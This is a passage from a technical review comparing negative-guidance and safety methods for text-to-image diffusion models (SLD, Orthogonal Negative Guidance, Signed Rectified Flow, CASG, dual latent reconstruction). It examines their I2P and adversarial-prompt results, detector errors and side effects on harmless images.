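Z(c) − η[Z(n) − (⟨Z(c), Z(n)⟩/‖Z(c)‖²)·Z(c)]

The calculation is separate for each token and each attention head, and it covers only what the image receives from the text. The negative branch reuses the image features from the prompt's branch, so both outputs refer to the same layout. When Ko and colleagues gave the negative branch its own image features, distortions resembling handbags and lampposts appeared in the pictures.

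Without the perpendicular step, images broke down before the concept was gone. The step protects the prompt's direction but doesn't limit the size of the output. If Z(c) has length 1 and the perpendicular part has length 0.6, the result at η = 4 has length 2.6. Normalized Attention Guidance would shrink such a vector if it exceeded the limit, but Ko and colleagues' formula would not.

Ko and colleagues built a test set of 200 prompts, each paired with something that the prompt doesn't mention but FLUX.1 dev tends to add, such as a bathtub in "A bathroom" or a top hat on a magician. They kept a pair only if the extra item appeared in at least two of four images. A vision-language model then judged whether the item was absent and rated image quality from 1 to 5. The times are for FLUX.1 dev on one type of GPU.

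| Method | Absent, schnell (4 steps) | Quality, schnell | Absent, dev (28 steps) | Quality, dev | Seconds per image, dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 24.5% | 4.48 | 14.4% | 4.73 | 25.6 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 31.4% | 2.46 | 71.1% | 3.91 | 50.4 |
| NASA | 66.4% | 4.07 | 66.6% | 4.29 | 47.9 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 58.3% | 4.45 | 66.6% | 4.66 | 45.0 |
| Value Sign Flip | 26.6% | 4.16 | 41.0% | 3.90 | 29.5 |
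| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | 85.3% | 4.39 | 86.9% | 4.63 | 46.7 |

The number of steps strongly affected how well the ordinary negative prompt worked. With 28 steps, it removed most of the extras but somewhat reduced image quality, while with four it removed few and ruined the images. Adding "without" and the object's name to the user's prompt worked even less well, with the object absent from only about 4% of images on either model.

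People agreed with the overall ranking. In a survey of 111 participants, Orthogonal Negative Guidance produced an image that matched the prompt and lacked the object in 70.8% of cases, compared with 46.2% for Normalized Attention Guidance and 52.0% for generating an image first and then removing the object with an editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit.

### Why the rankings disagree

Value Sign Flip is the best attention method in one table and the worst in the other, where its results on FLUX.1 schnell are barely better than with no guidance. NASA's removal rate on that model was 100% in Nguyen and colleagues' test and 66% in Ko and colleagues'.

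The choice of prompts partly explains why the results differ, since removing the wheels from a bike is a different task from removing an optional bathtub. Settings probably matter too. *VSF* reports a search over 66 settings for its own method, while Ko and colleagues used one setting per model and couldn't find satisfactory settings for NASA or Value Sign Flip on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Both comparisons used a version of NASA that the *VSF* researchers rewrote because the original code wasn't public. Each new method performed best on a collection its own developers had built, so it is too early to say which one removes objects best.

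The prompts also favour Orthogonal Negative Guidance because all 200 extras are things the user didn't ask for. The method probably shares Perp-Neg's weakness on explicit requests, which matters for safety.

### Signed Rectified Flow and unsafe content

The main tests of these attention methods cover image quality, everyday objects and artistic styles. Good results on objects such as bathtubs don't show that a method suppresses nudity, particularly against prompts written to produce it. Signed Rectified Flow, by Liao and colleagues, is the only one of the four newer methods whose main experiments include unsafe content.

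It applies the weight derived earlier to the velocity predictions of a flow model:

v(c) + [αr / (1 + α − αr)] · (v(c) − v(n))

As before, r is the unwanted distribution's probability divided by the wanted one's. With α = 1, the weight is about 0.05 at r = 0.1, 1 at r = 1, and 9 at r = 1.8. A classifier trained on noisy images can estimate r. The sampler can also start from r = 1, since both distributions begin as the same noise, and update r from the two velocities at each step.

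To suppress nudity, Liao and colleagues trained two small sets of additional weights (LoRA adapters) for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Given the same unsafe prompt, one adapter learns to produce a safe image and the other an unsafe one. The unsafe adapter indicates what to avoid, and the safe adapter indicates what to generate instead, which plain subtraction does not specify.

On adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the attack success rate fell from 15.19% to 6.33%, with similar CLIP and aesthetic scores on COCO captions. The two rates match 12 and 5 out of 79, the number of Ring-A-Bell prompts in several of the tests described earlier. If this test also used 79 prompts, seven fewer attacks succeeded. The result is encouraging, but the improvement is small for a method that requires training.

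The method can also use stored images as the unwanted distribution, without training a negative branch. The negative velocity then has an exact formula,

v(n) = (ȳ − z) / (1 − t)

where t is the share of the process completed and ȳ is an average of the stored images, weighted by how likely each is to have led to z. Liao and colleagues used this to stop an ImageNet model from copying its training images. For one class, it nearly matched the protection of a strong setting of the method from *Shielded Diffusion*, with a much better FID (2.03 compared with 7.41).

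Signed Rectified Flow needs two velocity predictions per step, as ordinary guidance does. On ImageNet, the classifier for r added another 11% to the sampling time and took about 10 hours to train on eight GPUs. The ImageNet comparison used at least 16 network evaluations per image, and the nudity test used an ordinary multi-step model. In a four-step model, the two predictions could diverge just as they do under ordinary guidance, and four large steps would be far from the continuous motion that the method's proof requires.

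## Tests on ordinary users' prompts

Most of the safety results so far come from adversarial prompts. I2P, the collection that Schramowski and colleagues built alongside SLD, instead measures how often a generator produces inappropriate images for prompts written by ordinary users. The users wrote these prompts before SLD existed, so none of them was an attempt to defeat it. A low score on I2P is evidence that a safeguard prevents accidental unsafe images, but it is little evidence that the safeguard resists deliberate attempts to produce them.

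### The I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues described their seven categories of inappropriate content with 26 keywords and phrases (the appendix lists only 25), such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism". They searched for each one on Lexica, a collection of images that users had made with Stable Diffusion, and took the prompts behind the top 250 results. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, with an average length of 20 tokens.

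Lexica's search compares the keyword with the image, so a prompt could enter the collection without containing any offensive words. Perspective API, an automatic scorer for toxic language, rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and its scores correlated only weakly with how often a prompt produced inappropriate images. A filter for offensive words would therefore miss nearly all of the prompts. Later papers sometimes call the prompts toxic anyway. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), for example, refers to "3,390 toxic prompts from I2P".

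Each prompt is in I2P because Stable Diffusion had already generated an image from it that was close to one of the search keywords. Typical requests presumably go wrong much less often than these prompts do, so an I2P score does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Another generator may also do better on I2P partly because nobody selected the prompts for that generator's failures.

### The 2022 results

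The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored them with Q16 and NudeNet combined. They used the same list of 20 terms for every category, both as SLD's safety concept and as the negative prompt.

| Category | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SLD Weak | SLD Medium | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
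| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual content | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Shocking images | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Overall | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

The negative prompt is within two percentage points of Medium in every category, so Medium offers no real gain in safety on this test.

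Despite these averages, some prompts still produce mostly inappropriate images with Strong or Max. Schramowski and colleagues also estimated how often the worst of 25 prompts from the set produces inappropriate images. On average, 96% of the images for that prompt are inappropriate without a safeguard, compared with 72% with Strong and 60% with Max.

Filtering sexual material out of the training data made little difference. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, scored 40% overall and 29% on the sexual prompts. SLD lowered the overall score to 28% at its Weak setting and 10% at Max, nearly the same as on version 1.4.

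### Detector errors

The 9% for Max is also roughly the false-positive rate that Schramowski and colleagues estimate for the two detectors. Their estimate is a judgement, and they don't report a separate count of false positives.

If they are right, 9% is about the lowest score this test can measure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table understates how well the stronger settings work. Suppose the detectors catch every inappropriate image and wrongly flag 9% of the others. If the true rate is x, the measured rate is

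x + 0.09(1 − x)

A measured rate of 39% then corresponds to a true rate of 33%, 18% to 10%, 13% to 4%, and 9% to zero. On these assumptions, Strong removes about 87% of the inappropriate images, rather than the two thirds calculated from the raw scores.

False positives distort the worst-prompt figures even more, because each added prompt is another chance for an error. With 200 prompts, the expected worst result for Max rises to almost 100% on the shocking prompts, compared with about 50% on the sexual ones. The researchers attribute much of this to Q16 and doubt that the measure suits large numbers of prompts.

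An abandoned experiment gives another reason for caution. Before building I2P, the researchers tried toxic sentences from a collection made for testing language models. Many of the resulting images contained little except random letters, yet the detectors flagged 40% of them all, about the same share as for I2P. Some of the flagged images may have been inappropriate, but it's hard to believe that all were.

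### The country experiment

Schramowski and colleagues also repeated their test of prompts that combine a country with the word "body", with SLD at its Strong setting. They classified these images with NudeNet alone, so Q16's errors don't affect the result. The share of nude images for "Japanese body" fell from over 75% to 12%, and the average over the 50 countries fell from 35% to 9.25%. Japan's share therefore went from more than twice the average to 1.3 times the average.

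Countries that produced a lot of nudity without SLD still tended to produce more than others with it. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of results was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One would expect this from a method that subtracts the same concept from every prompt, because it lowers nudity in general without removing the model's association between nudity and particular nationalities.

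Filtering the training data was more effective here than on I2P. Stable Diffusion 2.0 averaged 12% without a safeguard and 6% with SLD. The filter targeted nudity, the only content this experiment measures, while most I2P categories cover other content.

### Other models from 2023

In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) ran I2P on 11 models, again with ten images per prompt and the same two detectors. They compared a negative prompt with semantic guidance (SEGA), which they tuned to change images about as much as SLD's Strong setting does. The table shows six of the models.

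| Model | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 16% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 13% | 9% |
| AltDiffusion | 34% | 12% | 12% |
| MultiFusion | 31% | 6% | 4% |
| A version of Stable Diffusion tuned for sexualised images | 51% | 29% | 17% |
| Paella | 55% | 40% | 27% |

SEGA did better than the negative prompt on ten of the models and tied on AltDiffusion. Its advantage was largest on the two models that were worst to begin with.

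MultiFusion uses the same image-generating network as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but has a more capable text encoder, to which Brack and colleagues attribute its low scores. This is plausible because negative guidance relies on the encoder to interpret the text describing what to avoid, but one model is weak evidence. The 4% score also shows that the false-positive rate can't be 9% for every model. It must depend on the kind of images a model generates, so whether a score of 9% leaves real room for improvement could vary by model.

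Small differences between studies mean very little. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 35% on the sexual prompts in 2022 and 29% in this study, although the two teams shared members and used the same prompts, detectors and number of images. Brack and colleagues add that neither detector was developed for generated images, and that an image's style or quality may affect its score.

### Newer models

Newer generators aren't reliably safer. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) also generated ten images per I2P prompt and combined the Q16 and NudeNet detectors. The detectors flagged 24.7% of the images from FLUX.1 dev and 45.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large when the generators had no safeguard.

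SAFREE, the method that edits the prompt's embedding, lowered the rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 36.8% but raised it on FLUX.1 dev to 30.1%. Xue and colleagues adapted SAFREE to these models themselves, which may partly explain the poor results. Either way, an operator can't assume that a safeguard will work on a new architecture just because it worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The detectors flagged at least one of the ten images for 54% of prompts on FLUX.1 dev and 78% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. If every image on FLUX.1 dev had the same 24.7% chance of being flagged, whatever the prompt, the 54% would be about 94%. The risk is therefore concentrated in some of the prompts.

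I2P is a much milder test when only nudity counts. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) tested few-step models without a safeguard on I2P and on 1,000 more explicit prompts from another collection. They checked the images with NudeNet and the output filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Model and prompts | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by the output filter |
|---|---|---|
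| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, I2P | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, explicit prompts | 32.3% | 66.5% |
| FLUX.1 schnell, I2P | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| FLUX.1 schnell, explicit prompts | 23.5% | 56.2% |

The output filter flagged about three times as many of the I2P images as NudeNet did, so the measured size of the problem depends on the detector. Ziv and Sharif used the explicit prompts for their main results because they found I2P not explicit enough. A model with a low nudity score on I2P may still be likely to draw nudity on request.

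*InGuard* (2026) confirms that recent open models readily draw unsafe content. It tested five, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein, on its own prompts, and used a vision-language model to judge the images. Depending on the generator, 31% to 77% of the images for pornographic prompts were unsafe, as were 72% to 91% of those for gory prompts.

Evidence on negative guidance itself is harder to find for these models. Xue and colleagues compared SAFREE with methods that edit weights or internal activations, and Ziv and Sharif focused on concept erasure. Neither team reported an I2P score for a negative prompt or for SLD.

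### Different scores for the same method

Later papers report much worse I2P results for SLD at the same settings than the 2022 test did. In *PromptSafe* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images for 72.6% of the sexual prompts, and SLD lowered this only to 56.2% at Strong and 44.8% at Max. The 2022 test's figures were 35%, 9% and 6%. *PromptSafe* used a different detector, and its percentages all match whole numbers of images out of 201, so it probably tested only a small part of the sexual category.

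*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also used a selection of prompts, described as the "top-60", for six I2P categories. At SLD's Medium setting, Q16 flagged 37% to 83% of the images, depending on the category, compared with 14% to 30% in the original test. Higher rates are expected if these are the 60 prompts most likely to produce unsafe images.

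Papers that count body parts instead of images also report different totals. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, while *Selective Amnesia* reports 809. Safeguards' scores can be meaningfully compared only within one paper, where the prompts and detectors are the same.

### Conflict between categories of harm

All the SLD results in the 2022 test used one list covering all seven categories. *When Safety Collides*, by Xiang, Hong and colleagues, found that a longer list can protect much less than one naming only the relevant category.

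The researchers took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a collection for testing video generators, and applied SLD to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different parts of the standard list. They used NudeNet to classify the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 for those from the violent ones. The table shows the share of images classified as harmful.

| Safety concept | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
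|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

SLD removed nearly all the nudity when given only the sexual terms, but almost half the images were still harmful when it was given the full list, which includes those terms. The effect was weaker for violent prompts, where even an unrelated category of terms helped considerably.

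The proposed explanation is that the directions for different categories partly cancel. Suppose the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction for another category is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), so pushing against the average suppresses sexual content with only a fifth of the original strength. To check this, the researchers measured how closely the direction for the full list lined up with each category's direction. On sexual prompts, the match with the sexual direction was notably weak.

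SLD, however, encodes the whole list as one text rather than literally averaging seven directions, and the sexual terms may have less influence among 20 others. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* suggests that the choice of words matters too. On the same sexual prompts, a list of just the seven category names left 42.9% of the images harmful. The longest list, with 42 more detailed terms, left 25.8%, though it should have done worst if length were the whole problem.

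The main result holds up well across methods. With SAFREE, 32.6% of the images were harmful when only the sexual terms were used, compared with 63.0% for the full list. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rates were 7.8% and 18.2%, down from 51.0% without a safeguard. The evidence that terms from the wrong category can increase harm is weaker. The "hate" terms raised the rate on sexual prompts by 5.2 points in the main test, but by only 0.2 points with the detailed terms, and they lowered it slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.

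The remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), chooses one category at each step. It runs the network once for each category h and computes the cosine of the angle between

ε(h) − ε(∅) and ε(c) − ε(∅)

The user's prompt is currently steering most directly towards the category with the highest cosine, and SLD then uses only that category's terms. If the cosines are 0.3 for sexual content, 0.1 for violence and −0.1 for hate, SLD subtracts sexual content at this step and can switch to violence at the next. For SAFREE, CASG picks the category whose unsafe subspace contains most of the prompt's embedding.

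The researchers tested it on four collections with SLD at Max, using Q16 and NudeNet combined.

| Prompts | No safeguard | SLD Max | SLD Max with CASG |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The gain is large on T2VSafetyBench but small on I2P, where the full list already worked fairly well. On I2P, CASG lowered the rate for sexual content by 61%, to 6.1%, but the rate for harassment by only 1%. SAFREE benefited less, improving from 20.0% to 18.9% on I2P.

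CASG is slow because it makes a separate prediction for every category at every step. With seven categories, the time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. The researchers also tried having GPT-4o classify each prompt once, before generation. This lowered SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench to 12.3% but raised it on Unsafe Diffusion from 15.7% to 20.1%. They attribute the increase to misclassified prompts and to the chosen category staying fixed during generation.

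Rewording the list may also help, and it requires no additional network runs. Replacing the standard terms with synonyms lowered plain SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 14.8%, about two thirds of the improvement that CASG achieved. An operator who wants to block only nudity can also leave the other categories off the list.

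## Effects on image quality and on harmless images

A safeguard against nudity can harm a user's pictures in four ways:

- Artefacts: the picture has smeared faces, broken textures or oversaturated colours.
- Drift from the prompt: the picture looks fine, but something the user asked for is missing.
- Unnecessary change: the picture looks fine and fits the prompt, but it differs from the harmless one that the model would have drawn without the safeguard.
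- Suppression of legitimate content: the user asks for an anatomical drawing or a nude in oils, and the model adds clothes.

The usual measures detect some of these side effects better than others. FID against photographs and human quality ratings respond mainly to artefacts, while the CLIP score responds mainly to drift. FID against the model's own unguided images responds to any change, necessary or not. Suppressing legitimate content hardly affects any of these measures, because the test prompts rarely ask for such content.

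### Image quality with safe latent diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues computed FID on 30,000 COCO captions and asked people to compare images made with and without SLD. Lower scores are better for both FID and CLIP distance.

| Setting | FID | CLIP distance | Quality "better or equal" | Match to prompt "better or equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14.43 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Weak | 15.81 | 0.75 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
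| Medium | 16.90 | 0.75 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 18.28 | 0.76 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Max | 18.76 | 0.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

FID worsened at every step, by 30% in total, while the CLIP distance barely changed. The ratings covered images from 200 prompts in DrawBench, a collection for comparing text-to-image models, with ten images per prompt. Three paid raters judged each pair and could choose either image or say they had no preference.

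These percentages count every indifferent answer in SLD's favour, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that users slightly prefer images made with SLD. If raters favoured neither method overall and were indifferent a quarter of the time, they would choose each method's image in 37.5% of cases and SLD would be "better or equal" in 62.5%, which is about what the study found for quality.

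Raters preferred the original image 36 to 38% of the time for quality and 39 to 41% of the time for the match to the prompt. To show a preference for SLD, they would have to choose its image more often than that. The appendix gives some evidence of this at the stronger settings, where quality ratings shifted from indifference towards SLD's image. The share preferring the original stayed almost constant, so raters may have liked Max's images better.

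The researchers attribute the shift to stronger guidance making pictures more cheerful, with happy pets, for example. This is plausible, since the safety concept includes "suffering" and "cruelty". If they are right, SLD changed the mood of harmless pictures in a way that the raters liked but that someone illustrating an article about neglected animals might not.

### FID against the model's own images

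*Concept Removal Guidance* uses FID to measure how far each nudity safeguard changes the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It compares images generated from 1,000 COCO captions with and without the safeguard.

| Safeguard | FID from unguided images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.10 |
| SLD Medium | 57.1 | 30.83 |
| SLD Strong | 58.5 | 30.11 |
| SLD Max | 62.6 | 29.31 |
| SAFREE | 55.8 | 31.11 |
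| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 65.4 | 29.53 |
| Negative prompt with a fixed weight | 51.7 | 30.49 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 56.0 | 30.79 |
| Concept removal guidance | 36.1 | 30.85 |

The 62.6 for Max here isn't comparable with the 18.76 in the SLD study, which used photographs as the reference. Even the unguided model scores 14.43 against photographs. The reference here is the unguided model's own images, so any change to them can raise the score, including one that improves the picture.

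FID also depends on the number of images. The standard version describes each image with 2,048 numbers, and 1,000 images are too few to estimate reliably how those numbers vary together, which inflates the score. *Decoupled Safety Control* shows a milder version of this effect, where SAFREE with the added control procedure had an FID of 20.95 on the first 10,000 COCO captions and 17.14 on all 30,000.

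Even within the table above, an FID in the fifties is a poor indicator of how strongly a safeguard intervened. At one weak setting, dynamic negative guidance let through 88% of MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, compared with 95% without a safeguard, and its FID was 52.9. At a strong setting, it let through only 8% and its FID was 57.3. Going from almost no protection to strong protection therefore added about four points, so most of the score must come from something other than the safeguard's strength.

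Random noise likely contributes to the FID scores. The sampler in this test adds fresh noise at every step, so two runs that draw different noise produce different pictures regardless of the safeguard. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the FID of concept removal guidance halved to 17.6, and that of the fixed negative prompt fell to 45.5. The paper doesn't compare two sets of unguided images made from different noise, which would show how much of the score comes from noise alone.

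FID measured against photographs has the opposite problem, because it can improve while the images follow their prompts less closely. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, SAFREE with the control procedure had a better FID than unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4 (20.95 versus 25.04) but a lower CLIP score (30.36 versus 31.38). Strong classifier-free guidance can worsen FID, so a safeguard that partly counteracts it might improve FID for reasons unrelated to safety.

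### Adaptive strength and the tradeoff

Concept removal guidance acts only when its estimate of the unwanted concept exceeds a threshold, so it should leave many harmless images unchanged. Its low FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is consistent with this. It also had a lower FID than the fixed negative prompt (25.1 versus 40.9) on PartiPrompts, a more varied collection of 1,632 prompts. This advantage nearly disappeared on newer models.

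| FID from unguided images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 55.8 | 55.1 | 37.1 |
| Negative prompt with a fixed weight | 51.7 | 44.8 | 35.8 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 56.0 | 50.3 | 34.1 |
| Concept removal guidance | 36.1 | 44.8 | 35.5 |

On both newer models, concept removal guidance suppressed more nudity than the fixed negative prompt while changing harmless images by a similar amount. Its main advantage for harmless images, leaving them closer to the originals, was clear only on the oldest of the three models.

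The researchers also varied the threshold on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the most direct test of whether adaptive strength removes the tradeoff between safety and fidelity.

| Threshold | FID from unguided images | CLIP score | Successful MMA-Diffusion attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31.2 | 30.99 | 21% |
| 30 (default) | 36.1 | 30.85 | 16% |
| 15 | 42.5 | 30.67 | 13% |
| 0 | 52.1 | 30.42 | 8% |

With concept removal guidance, every gain in safety still changed harmless images more, but the tradeoff was much better than with a fixed weight. At a threshold of 0, it changed harmless images about as much as the fixed negative prompt did, but let through 8% of the attacks instead of 45%. Suppressing violence as well as nudity worsened FID from 36.1 to 43.2.

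FID and the average CLIP score can't show which images a safeguard damages. FID compares whole sets of images, and COCO captions mostly describe ordinary scenes such as kitchens, traffic and pets. If a safeguard ruined the 10 pictures of swimmers in a set of 1,000 and left the rest untouched, neither score would change much.

An adaptive method applies its strongest corrections to images that resemble the unwanted concept, including harmless ones such as a photograph of a statue or a breastfeeding mother. It may therefore do less damage than a fixed weight to ordinary images but more to borderline ones, which these tests barely cover.

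### Unrelated artists and faces

A better way to find unintended effects is to suppress one concept and check whether the model can still generate similar ones. *Concept Removal Guidance* applies this test to Stable Diffusion 1.4, suppressing "Van Gogh" on 100 prompts for paintings in the style of Van Gogh, Picasso, Warhol, Caravaggio or Rembrandt. Three vision-language models and 30 people identified the style of each image. The people chose from the five names after seeing reference works by each painter.

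The first table shows how often the judges still recognised Van Gogh's style, where lower means better suppression.

| Judge | No safeguard | Fixed negative prompt | Dynamic negative guidance | Concept removal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 35% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL | 85% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| People | 84% | 38% | 30% | 26% |

The second shows how often they recognised the other four painters, where higher means less collateral damage.

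| Judge | No safeguard | Fixed negative prompt | Dynamic negative guidance | Concept removal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 74% | 70% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 85% | 69% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99% | 80% | 71% | 79% |
| People | 80% | 82% | 72% | 82% |

According to GPT-4o, the fixed negative prompt clearly damaged the other painters' styles, but people saw no damage. GPT-4o's score fell from 90% to 74%, a difference of 13 out of 80 images if the prompts were split evenly between the five painters. People may have missed subtle changes because they had only five very different painters to choose from, and an image with a weakened Warhol style still looks more like a Warhol than a Rembrandt. They also agreed with each other on only 68% of images on average, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. But a difference that people don't notice may not matter much to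 users.

The result for dynamic negative guidance is more certain because all four kinds of judge found a loss. Although the method adapts its strength during generation, it damaged the other painters' styles more than the fixed negative prompt did. Adaptive strength therefore doesn't protect neighbouring concepts by itself, and the result depends on how well a method estimates whether the unwanted concept is present.

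The effect on harmless images also depends on the target. With the fixed negative prompt suppressing the style of Kelly McKernan, a contemporary illustrator, GPT-4o recognised four unrelated styles in 65% of images, compared with 64% without a safeguard.

In a similar test with actors' faces on Stable Diffusion XL, the results again depended on which model judged the images. The researchers suppressed Brad Pitt and measured how often the judges recognized four other actors. With the fixed negative prompt, recognition fell from 93% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but only from 100% to 96% with Qwen3-VL. Concept removal guidance did about as well, at 76% and 96% respectively. When the target was Leonardo DiCaprio, Qwen3-VL's recognition rate for the other actors fell from 99% to 96% with the fixed negative prompt and to 88% with concept removal guidance. This adaptive method suppressed both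 targets far more effectively, so it may have intervened more.

### Legitimate content near the boundary

Some collections of unsafe prompts include requests that many people would consider legitimate. The examples in *Decoupled Safety Control* include an underwear advertisement, a painting of nude bathers by a river, and a female body as painted by the seventeenth-century artist Artemisia Gentileschi. The tests treat these as attacks, so a safeguard that covers the bathers gets a better safety score. The study's human annotators judged whether images were unsafe, but nobody scored whether a safeguard had spoiled a reasonable request.

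Whether this counts as damage depends on the operator's policy. A children's application should probably refuse all three requests, whereas a museum or an art school would want at least the two paintings. SLD has no explicit rule for distinguishing art from pornography. Its Weak setting may leave an oil painting intact, but only because it removes less overall. An operator who chooses a stronger setting to stop pornography will probably lose the paintings too.

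Over-refusal benchmarks such as OVERT test models on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. But negative guidance never refuses, so counting refusals would give it a perfect score. A fair test would check whether the image still contains the harmless content the user asked for. For example, a diagram for breast self-examination is useless if the model covers the breasts with a bikini. COCO captions and DrawBench can't provide this evidence because neither focuses on medical or artistic nudity.

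There is also little evidence about different groups of people. In the country test described earlier, Stable Diffusion linked European, Asian and Oceanian countries with nudity far more often than African or American ones, so SLD had much more to remove for some nationalities than for others. The test counted only the remaining nudity, so it doesn't show whether SLD also damaged harmless pictures, or did so more often for some groups. It also wasn't designed to compare results by gender or skin tone.

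The effects on harmless images may differ across cultures. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that what the model treats as inappropriate may reflect the attitudes of the groups represented in its training data. The Q16 detector has a related limitation, because the moral ratings behind it came from studies in the United States. Both the safeguard and the detector could treat a ritual or a style of dress as unsafe even if people elsewhere consider it normal. The test would then count the change to the image as a success.

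### Dual latent reconstruction

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, present a method designed to remove unsafe content while keeping the rest of the scene. It mixes in a safe alternative instead of subtracting the unwanted concept. A detector first assigns the prompt to one of I2P's seven categories, each of which has a safe counterpart, such as "full clothing" for sexual content and "a beautiful natural scene" for shocking content. The sampler then runs two generations from the same starting noise, one with the user's prompt and one with the safe text, and combines their latents:

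0.05 · z(user) + 0.95 · z(safe)

If a number in the latent is 0.40 with the user's prompt and 0.10 with the safe text, the mixed value is 0.115. The operator can change the weights to keep more of the original. Mixing continues until the cosine similarity between the combined latent and the starting noise falls below 0.95. According to the printed formula, the sampler then uses only the user's prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description, which says that the early steps preserve the scene and the later steps remove the unsafe content.

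Q16 and NudeNet flagged 48.9% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts without a safeguard, 13.5% with SLD's Strong setting, and 12.8% with dual latent reconstruction at the weights above. The difference between the two methods is too small to mean much, especially since Vice and colleagues reused results from earlier papers where they could. Their safety tests also used I2P's category labels instead of the detector's predictions. The full system may perform worse, because the language-model version of the detector chose the right category for only about 56% of I2P prompts.

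Results also varied widely by category. Only 2.7% of images for shocking prompts were still inappropriate, compared with 21.5% for SLD, but the rate for sexual prompts was 18.0%, compared with 7.8% for SLD. The low rate for shocking prompts may partly reflect loss of the original scene, because mixing in 95% of "a beautiful natural scene" could turn the picture into a landscape. The main paper uses selected pictures to support its claim that scenes are preserved, and Vice and colleagues acknowledge that mixing latents can add or remove parts of an image.

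The method should not change images from harmless prompts as long as the detector recognises those prompts as harmless. The detector flagged about 99% of I2P prompts, but I2P contains only prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. The figure therefore does not measure how often the detector flags harmless prompts, which determines how many users with harmless prompts receive an altered image.

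Vice and colleagues also tested how concept erasure affects harmless phrases close to the unsafe concepts. They asked ChatGPT for ten of these phrases for each unsafe category, including "gut-wrenching laughter" and "shooting for the stars". For three methods that edit the model's weights, they measured how much closer each phrase moved to what the model produces for an empty prompt, a sign that the phrase had lost meaning. The average shift was 13.5 to 17.5 points for the harmless phrases and 12.8 to 18.3 for the unsafe concepts, so the edits affected both about equally. In one example, removing violence from the model also removed the knife and the meat from a picture of a chef at work.

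They then combined this shift with the share of unsafe images in a single index, where higher is better:

100 − ½ · (unsafe images in % + shift of harmless phrases)

SLD's Strong setting scores 93.3 on the index. SafeCLIP, one of the edited models, scores 75.0, slightly below the 75.6 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safeguard. But the researchers measured the shift only for the edited models and set it to zero for SLD and their own method, because neither changes the weights. SLD can still change the images users see, even when the prompt is harmless. If its shift were 13.5, the lowest among the edited models, its index would fall to 86.5. It would still rank above all three edited models, whose highest score is 79.6, but its lead would shrink by about half.

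## Tests with adversarial prompts

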